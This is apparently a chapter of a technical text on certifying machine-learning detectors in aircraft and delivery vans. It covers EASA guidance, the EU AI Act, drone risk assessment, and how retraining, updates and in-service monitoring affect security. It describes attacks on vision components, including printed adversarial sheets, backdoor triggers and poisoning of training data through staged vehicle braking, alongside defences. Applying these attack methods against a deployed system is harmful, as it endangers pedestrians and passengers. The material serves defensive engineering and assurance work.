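Aviation authorities have said more than road authorities about attacks on learned components, but most of it is still guidance. Applicants can use Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) to prepare for approval until binding rules exist. Section 2.3 (from page 40) contains its three information-security objectives: identifying the risks (IS-01), documenting how to reduce them (IS-02) and verifying that the measures work (IS-03).

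Under IS-01, applicants should consider evasion, poisoning and what EASA calls oracle attacks, in which someone feeds a model chosen inputs and studies its outputs. EASA warns against treating oracle attacks only as a loss of trade secrets, so the threat analysis should include someone who experiments with the computer from a scrapped van.

As an example for IS-03, EASA suggests using a technique called STRIP to check for poisoning before the component enters service. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input image and compares the model's answers. The answers normally change with the overlay, but if the image contains a backdoor's trigger, the model keeps giving the answer the attacker chose, which exposes the trigger. The method needs an image that contains the trigger, though, and before the component enters service the attacker may be the only person who has one. Finding no trigger would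 therefore be weak evidence that the van's supplier delivered a network that hadn't been poisoned.

EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and expects the protection of a learned component to degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely and securely under attacks that nobody foresaw. Applicants still have to do the analysis. EASA allows a backup system to make up for gaps in learning assurance or in explaining what the model does, but not for gaps in meeting the information-security objectives. The van's lidar would count as a protection, but the developers would have to verify its effect and still list the threats to the camera.

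### EASA's limit on criticality

Aviation engineers assign each item of software or hardware a development assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A is for catastrophic failures, such as the loss of an aircraft, level B for hazardous failures, level C for major and level D for minor. EASA does not currently accept machine-learning components that contain items at level A or B. Applicants also may not lower the levels of items inside the component. Air traffic control and other ground systems use different scales, and for these EASA excludes assurance levels 1 to 3 on one scale and software levels 1 and 2 on the other.

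EASA gives two reasons for the limit: its limited experience and the lack of ways to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limit as it gains experience. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more caution. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says that systems whose reasoning people cannot follow are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and it insists on the same certification standards as any other aircraft system.

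The limit reduces what an attacker can gain by deceiving a learned component, because the component's failure should not directly cause a catastrophe. It does not make the component harder to deceive, so the first printed pattern that someone tries could fool a level C component, and the applicant would still have to discover this under IS-01 to IS-03.

### From guidance to aviation rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The proposed requirements depend on a system's authority and its effect on safety. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit criticality and forbid safety-related systems from learning in operation, so developers would retrain offline and introduce each new model as a controlled change. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence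 Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) also reports room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the consultation would close in February 2026. It also named members of the group that helped write the proposal, including the US Federal Aviation Administration, Amazon, Boeing and Thales. Such companies know the technology well, but some of them will have to comply with the rules, so comments from outsiders matter for the same reason that a challenger matters to an assurance case.

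The proposal is not yet binding. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its recent work to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and did not list the second notice. It did list Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person supervises from a distance or not at all.

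Part-IS, EASA's set of rules on information security, consists of two regulations, which EASA says have applied since 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026. They require aviation organisations, such as manufacturers and airlines, to manage security risks that could affect safety. According to the concept paper, for a company that trains models, this includes the risk that someone poisons data during development. Like the certificate for a carmaker's management system, Part-IS covers how an organisation works, so a design company could comply with it and still submit a detector that fails its attack tests.

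Engineers are also waiting for ED-324, known in America as ARP6983, the first industry standard for developing aviation systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, the joint committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

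The first edition will cover only models trained offline on labelled examples. It stops at level C for aircraft, as EASA does, but would allow ground systems one level higher than EASA accepts. EASA could therefore refuse an applicant who has followed the standard.

Information security is outside the scope of ED-324. The SAE International and EUROCAE slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, which is reasonable for glare or rain but does not account for an attacker who looks for the few inputs on which a good detector fails. A separate group is writing a report on information security for AI-based systems, which EUROCAE lists as a draft with the same target date as ED-324. Until both documents are published, an applicant has to combine ED-324's draft methods with EASA's three security objectives.

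### Drones and SORA

Many drones never go through the certification that an airliner needs. In the EU, the operator of a moderate-risk flight applies to a national authority for permission, usually with a specific operations risk assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, notes that EASA also addressed its consultation on NPA 2025-07 to unmanned aviation, so drone operators may later have to meet the requirements proposed there as well as those of SORA.

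The operator of a delivery drone would first work out the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the air risk from the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together these give a level from I to VI, which determines how robust the operator's safety measures must be, from staff training to the radio link.

Robustness combines integrity, which is how much a measure reduces the risk, and assurance, which is how well the operator can prove that reduction. Low assurance requires only a declaration by the operator, medium assurance requires supporting evidence, and high assurance requires a check by a competent third party. Robustness is the lower of the two levels, so a measure with high integrity but only a declaration behind it has low robustness.

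The original method does not analyse attackers. JARUS has added a cyber safety extension that attaches security criteria to the existing safety measures. These criteria become stricter as the required robustness rises. The extension suits threats such as a hijacked radio link or falsified satellite positions.

Setting the level of required evidence by where a drone flies works less well for learned components, because the level doesn't depend on how easily the drone can be deceived. A small drone that follows its owner across an empty field would get a low level, but the printed umbrella that drew commercial drones close enough to catch would work just as well there. The low level may be fair for people on the ground, because a small drone that crashes in an empty field will probably hurt nobody. An operator who also wants to protect the drone from capture has to ask for more evidence than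 the authority does.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers have to take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The measures for each should prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, and control their effects. The Act sets no thresholds for how well these measures must work.

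A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to fill in the detail. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, sets out separate measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion. It also has clauses on tests for resistance to poisoning, on adversarial testing with stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and on red teams. These match much of what the van's developers did for R1.

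The 2 m² printed sheet is too large to be the "small perturbation" by which the draft defines an adversarial example. Using the sheet does count as model evasion, which the draft defines as any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider who tested only tiny changes to pixels could claim to have covered adversarial examples, so an assessor should ask specifically about model evasion.

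The draft leaves providers considerable freedom. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, they may use another and justify the choice in their documentation. CEN-CENELEC warns that the measures cannot guarantee protection against all attacks. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so providers will probably still have to choose numbers like R1's limit of 1 in 100 themselves.

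Article 15 does not apply to the van directly. Vehicles and aircraft remain under existing sector laws, which the Act amends. The amendments require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under those laws. Article 108 amends the aviation law, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards applying it. Articles 107 and 109 amend the laws on vehicle approval. The Act's provisions on poisoning and evasion will therefore affect the van's developers only when they appear in vehicle rules.

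The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU product-safety law. Neither deadline applies to the van, whose timetable depends on the sector rules.

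The draft standard may be late too. CEN-CENELEC lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date, but the draft went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months after that step was due. Even after publication, following the standard won't create a legal presumption of compliance until the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

### What each regime requires

| Regime | Threat analysis | Robustness evidence | Independent assessment | Status in October 2026 |
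|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Required for each vehicle type | Tests of the manufacturer's protections, with no limit for a deceived detector | Authority or testing company checks a sample | In force |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | TARA | Tests of the security requirements, with no set pass mark | Depends on the risk | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None for deliberate attack | Evidence that the learned component meets its safety requirements | Follows the reviews in ISO 26262 | Published, voluntary |
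| UL 4600 | Security is a topic in the safety case | Whatever the case needs, with no set pass mark | Required | Published, voluntary |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety risks, with cybersecurity mainly under Regulation 155 | Simulation, track and road tests | Authority assesses the safety case and management system | Adopted, not yet in force |
| EASA concept paper | IS-01, including evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks | IS-03, and tests in adverse conditions | Authority, with independent checks of some objectives | Guidance, Issue 03 proposed |
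| NPA 2025-07 | Risk assessment that includes hazards specific to AI | Checks of performance and robustness, then monitoring in service | Oversight by aviation authorities | Proposal, second notice outstanding |
| Part-IS | Risks to the organisation's work, including poisoned data | None for an individual product | Authority oversees the organisation | In force |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Outside its scope | Performance at agreed thresholds | Authority, during certification | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
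| SORA with cyber extension | Threats to the flight's safety measures | From a declaration to tested evidence | Third party only at high assurance | In use |
| AI Act, Article 15, with prEN 18282 | Threats and weaknesses specific to AI | Poisoning tests, adversarial tests and red teams | Sector law decides for vehicles and aircraft | Duties postponed, standard in draft |

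## Updating the component and the threat model

The authority approves the van with one set of weights and one assurance case. Either can become outdated in service when researchers publish new attacks, suppliers change or the operator wants to serve more streets. The developers therefore decide in advance which events require them to revisit the threat model, and which earlier results they can no longer rely on after each event.

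### Events that reopen the threat model

| Event | What the developers redo | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new attack | The threat list and the feasibility rating, then R1's track test if the attack works on the van's detector | The HARA and the tests of R2 to R6 |
| A van hits someone, nearly does so, or stops for no reason | The threat scenario or hazard behind the incident, and every claim in the assurance case that it contradicts | Claims that do not depend on what went wrong |
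| A new camera or lidar | The data-flow diagram, the stopping distance, the tests of R1, R5 and R7, and the lidar's limit of 1 failure in 1,400 | The tests of R3, R4 and R6 |
| A new network supplier or annotation contractor | The list of insiders, the tests of R2 and R3, the search for backdoors, and everything that retraining requires | The tests of R4 to R6 |
| A wider operational design domain (ODD), such as 50 km/h roads | Nearly everything, starting with the stakeholders' losses and the HARA | The tests of R2 to R4 and R6 |
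| Retraining | The ordinary accuracy test, the digital attacks, and the tests of R1 and R7 | The HARA, the tests of R3 to R6 and most of the lidar results |

The developers can often check a new attack with little effort by printing the published pattern and driving the van towards it. If the pattern works, they raise the attack's risk to 5, since anyone can copy it. If it fails, they record the version number of the weights beside the result, since the pattern may work on the next version.

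Most of the lidar results remain valid after the detector is retrained, because the testers blocked the detector's output during the lidar test approaches. This saves about 35 days on the track. However, if the retrained detector fails mostly in conditions that also weaken the lidar, such as heavy rain, the developers should test the lidar again.

The van's developers need someone to notice these events. The framework by Zhang and colleagues includes a security engineer for machine-learning operations, who tests security and responds to incidents. An engineer in this role on the van project needs the authority to reopen the threat model. The developers also need a fixed yearly review in case the engineer has missed something.

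### Why retraining is not a small patch

When a programmer corrects a line of braking software, engineers can trace which functions use that line and retest them. Retraining can change every weight in the detector, and because the detector uses the same weights on every image, its output on any image may change.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has only two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies the first by how clearly a person's legs show and the second by how clearly the head and shoulders show, and it reports a pedestrian if the sum is at least 1. A woman behind a pram scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the detector misses her. A man bending to tie his shoe scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so it finds him. The developers retrain it on pictures of people with prams, which changes the weights to 0.7 and 1.5. The woman now scores 0.14 + 0.90 = 1.04, and the man 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93. The detector now finds her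 but misses him, which the developers did not intend.

When an updated model misclassifies an input that the old model classified correctly, researchers call the error a negative flip. According to *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), the share of negative flips is often of the same order of magnitude as the accuracy gain from the update. Even two models trained with the same network and data can have the same error rate but misclassify different images.

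An update can also make a component vulnerable to attacks on inputs where the old version resisted them. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven published image classifiers trained to resist attack. When they replaced one classifier with another that was more robust on average, attacks still succeeded against the new one on roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the test images where the old one had resisted them.

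They also fine-tuned the newer classifiers, which means they continued training a finished model. One method was meant to preserve the old classifier's correct answers on ordinary images. The table shows its most extreme result beside that of a method the researchers designed to preserve resistance too.

| Classifier | Errors on ordinary images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 15.48% | 44.05% |
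| New, before fine-tuning | 12.89% | 40.65% |
| New, fine-tuned to preserve ordinary answers | 5.35% | 84.05% |
| New, fine-tuned to preserve resistance as well | 11.81% | 40.45% |

A team that measured only ordinary errors would have chosen the third classifier, which was by far the easiest to attack. The fourth avoided this problem, but it gave up most of the gain in accuracy and still lost its resistance on 4.85 per cent of the images. All these results come from tiny images with small changes to their pixels, so the percentages do not apply to a printed sheet in the street.

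In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured the resistance of 231 models to attack throughout fine-tuning. On one set of photographs, ordinary accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 training steps with most methods. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25 per cent at step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent. The van's developers could therefore save the weights at intervals and attack each saved version, since the version with the highest ordinary accuracy may not be the one to release.

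Li and colleagues also tested the models on pictures in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches of objects that the models had learned from photographs. Accuracy on these pictures rose and fell with ordinary accuracy. If accuracy in rain and fog does too, a retrained detector could do better in every weather test while becoming easier to attack.

Developers can try to repair the loss by including attacked images in the fine-tuning, but *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that this can leave ordinary accuracy far below what normal fine-tuning achieves, sometimes so far that the model is useless. This matters for the van because its developers start from a supplier's network that may never have been trained on attacked images.

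Compression, which makes a network smaller or faster, can also make it easier to attack. Some developers train a network to rely on a few strong neurons so that they can remove the rest. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) show that such a network amplifies changes in a few directions much more than in others. An attacker who finds one of those directions needs only a small change to the image, and training on attacked images does not remove the problem. Earlier findings were mixed, and some suggest that moderate compression can improve resistance to attack. If the van's developers compress the detector to meet R7's limit of 0.1 s per frame, they will have to test R1 again.

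### A better detector that fails

Suppose the vans often brake late for people with prams, so the developers retrain the detector on new images and compare the retrained version with the one in service. The figures are invented.

| Measure | In service | Retrained | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed in ordinary test images | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Approaches in which the best printed sheet hides the pedestrian | 0.8% | 6% | 1% |

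The retrained detector passes the accuracy test but fails R1. If the lidar only just meets its own limit, the chance of a collision during the week that a hostile sheet stays up rises from 0.8 in 100 to about 6 in 100. The developers had agreed on a maximum of 1 in 100.

The van's testers could easily have missed this if they had reused the sheets from the approval tests, which were designed to deceive the old weights. Angioni and colleagues prepared new attacks against each classifier for this reason, and the testers have to make new sheets for each version. Testing should at least reveal a bad version quickly. If attacks truly succeed on 6 per cent of approaches, the testers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success within 49 approaches, or a little over three hours of driving.

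The developers would again have to guess how often attacks will occur to conclude that the retrained detector would prevent more harm. The project manager might still argue for it because the vans meet thousands of ordinary pedestrians for every attacker. But keeping the old version also does little harm if the lidar catches most of the people the camera misses. The manager's argument would be much stronger if people with prams were being hurt. The old version would then be unacceptable too, and the developers would have to slow the vans down until a new version passed both tests.

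The developers reject the retrained detector and train another, adding attacked images to the training data and penalising any loss of resistance to attack. If the new detector misses 3.6 per cent of pedestrians and passes R1's track test in both kinds of lighting, they can install it in the vans.

### Staged rollout and rollback

The new detector first runs on one van alongside the old one, which still controls the brakes. Engineers look at the frames on which the two disagree. The new detector then takes over on that van for a week, on three vans for another week, and finally on all ten. Before the rollout begins, the developers write down what will stop it, such as a pedestrian reported too late, a frame that takes longer than 0.1 s to process, or more than 45 false reports an hour.

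A small trial is enough to detect a change in the rate of common errors. At the usual 36 false reports an hour, one van produces 288 in an eight-hour day. At 45 an hour it produces 360, a difference of more than four standard deviations if the reports are independent. The trial reveals almost nothing about attacks, because nobody is likely to attack a particular van in a given week. It limits how many people a mistake can affect, but it can't replace the track test.

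To prepare for a rollback, the developers should re-sign the old weights under a new version number, as R4 requires, and test this package before the rollout begins. If the update fixed a security weakness, rolling back restores that weakness, so the vans have to drive more slowly or stay in the depot.

An update can also fail halfway. The certification company UL advises that a vehicle must then be able to return to its previous state. The van can do this by keeping the old weights until the new ones have passed every check. But someone who repeatedly interrupts the download could keep a van on a version with a known weakness. The operator's server should therefore check the installed version each morning and stop any van with an outdated version from going out.

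### Monitoring the vans in service

The van's developers can borrow two of EASA's objectives for aircraft. Under SA-02, applicants identify which data to record so that they can detect problems in service and check that their design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, they define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for those assumptions. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service, which would show whether the safety margin has shrunk.

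For example, the limit of 1 failure in 140,000 approaches assumes that each van approaches a person beside the same sheet at most 20 times a day. If a new delivery round raises this to 40, ten vans make 2,800 approaches in a week, and the weekly chance of a collision doubles to 2 in 100 even though the detector has not changed. The developers could check the number of approaches to a pedestrian at each place every week, with a target of 20 per van per day, and act if it reaches 25.

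They can also look for attacks by counting how often the lidar detects something the size of a person and the camera detects nobody. Suppose the ten vans record 50 such disagreements a day, spread evenly over 500 places. If a sheet at one crossing adds five, the daily total rises to 55, which is within normal variation. But that crossing would ordinarily have one disagreement in ten days. If disagreements occur at random, five in one day at any of the 500 places would happen less than once in 10,000 days. The developers should therefore count disagreements by place and send someone to inspect any place with an unusually high count. The cause may be a new advertisement rather than an attack, but that is also useful to know.

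This method fails if the attacker deceives both sensors, since both then indicate a clear road. It also depends on unaltered records.

### Training on images from the street

Vans in service record the situations that the detector handles badly, so developers want to train on those recordings. Doing so also lets strangers influence the training data, because anyone who can make a van brake hard can have a scene of their choice recorded.

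The danger remains even if every label is correct. Suppose someone repeatedly makes the vans brake beside a certain poster when no pedestrian is there. If the vans save 30 seconds of video at 10 frames a second each time, forty stops produce 12,000 images of the poster, and the annotators correctly draw no boxes on them. A detector trained on these images may learn to associate the poster with an empty pavement, and later miss a person standing in front of it.

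The developers can first establish provenance by having the van's computer sign each saved image together with the time, the place, the version of the weights and the reason for saving it. This satisfies R2 and prevents anyone from adding images from elsewhere. The 12,000 poster images would still pass this check, because the vans did take them.

The images then go into quarantine, a store that the training software cannot read. After a month, the repeated stops stand out as a cluster. A limit of 100 images from any one place per training round would cut the number of poster images from 12,000 to 100 and also keep an ordinary busy crossing from dominating the data.

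Engineers group the images by location for review, since a single picture of a poster looks harmless. They can also train one detector with the new batch and one without it, then compare how each responds to people standing beside objects that appear unusually often. For the most valuable scenes, such as a woman with a pram, developers can replace the street images with scenes staged on their own site, with their own posters in the background. This takes longer but prevents strangers from controlling what appears in the pictures.

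The developers sign the finished model. The signature should cover the weights, the list of training images, the version of the training code and the test report. If they discover a poisoned batch of images a year later, they can find every model version trained on it.

### Rules on change

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates for road vehicles. An authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing updates, and the manufacturer records each update's purpose, which functions it may affect, and whether it has passed verification and validation. The vehicle must not be drivable during an update that could make driving unsafe. In the EU, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the software-update rules have applied since 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose manufacturers change approved characteristics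 by software after registration. The rules cover updates made by cable in a workshop as well as over the air, as the software company itemis notes.

The manufacturer also has to assess whether an update affects the type approval. Under the regulation, this includes whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle. They may still do so after a line of code is corrected, but this is hard to defend after a detector is retrained for any test that involved detection, because the detector may now respond differently to the same scene.

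ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, describes how to organise software updates, from preparing the package to running the campaign that delivers it. It helps the developers deliver new weights to the right vans, but they still have to show by other means that the weights are good.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Resistance to attack is one of those requirements, so a retrained system that became much easier to deceive could count as substantially modified even if its accuracy improved. The Act sets no threshold for how much resistance must be lost, and it does not apply to the van directly.

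The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers agree on changes with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new submission.

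| Rules | What developers do | What leads to further action |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Assess, test and record each update | An update that affects the type approval |
| ISO 24089 | Organise updates and their delivery | Problems found during the campaign |
| EASA's SA-02 and SA-03 | Record data in service and compare them with thresholds | Signs that a design assumption no longer holds |
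| EU AI Act | Compare each change with the original assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| FDA change control plan | Describe changes and their tests in advance | A change outside the plan |

### Whether plans approved in advance suit vehicles and aircraft

A plan for the van could allow new weights for the same network, camera, lidar and ODD. Each version would have to pass the accuracy test, R1 and R7, and then go through the staged rollout. A faster van, a new sensor or a change to the emergency brake would fall outside the plan. The retrained detector with the 6 per cent attack success rate would fail without the authority having to examine it.

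The plan is weak because attackers can change their methods after the authority has approved it. If the plan named ten sheets, the developers could keep passing the test long after someone had invented a new one. The plan should instead require testers who know the current defence to design new sheets for each version, and it should expire after a year so that the authority has to review the threat list again.

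The manufacturer would also judge its own updates. A company with a delayed product has a reason to stop looking for a better sheet, and fewer outsiders would see the result than at the first approval. An independent tester could run R1, and the authority could receive the report a few days before the rollout and have the right to stop the update. Repeated updates also give weak detectors more chances to pass R1 by luck.

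With these conditions, a plan suits the van reasonably well, mainly because the lidar and the brake stay the same when the detector changes. It is much less suitable for a system in which one network both steers and brakes, since every update would change the part that prevents collisions. For aircraft, a plan could work for components at the lower assurance levels that EASA accepts, with an independent system able to take over. EASA has too little experience with learned components to approve a wide range of future changes, and an airliner can usually go longer without a better detector than a van whose detector has a newly published weakness.

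### Fast fixes and slow approval

Suppose a researcher publishes a pattern, and the developers find the same day that it hides a pedestrian from the van's detector in 1 approach in 20. Retraining the detector and testing it against digital attacks takes a week, and R1's track test takes another. If reapproval then takes three months, the vans will spend about 15 weeks with a weakness that anyone can exploit.

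Skipping the tests to save time would be unsafe. The rejected detector had an attack success rate of 6 per cent, so a hasty fix like it would be worse than the published weakness it was meant to repair. A fix can also block the new pattern but let an old one work again.

The developers should test a published pattern before they react to it, or a false claim would be enough to slow the whole fleet. If the pattern works, they can limit the vans to 20 km/h the same day and repair the detector afterwards. A van needs 6.6 m to stop at that speed, so it has about 42 frames to detect a pedestrian first visible at 30 m, compared with 20 frames at 30 km/h. The gain is smaller if the pattern causes long runs of misses, and a track test will show whether the vans have to stay in the depot instead. If the original approval includes the lower speed as a setting, the operator can use it immediately.

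In aviation, when EASA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive that requires operators to act within a set time. Such a directive could require them to switch off a learned component, provided the aircraft can fly safely without it.

Regulators are trying to shorten the wait for road vehicles. A UN proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would separate software versions for vehicles already on the road from those for new ones, and avoid repeating tests where possible. Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, would no longer require manufacturers to declare every change of software version. Less paperwork would help the van's developers, but they should still repeat the test for R1 when the weights change, because the result for the old weights does not show how the new ones respond to a new sheet.
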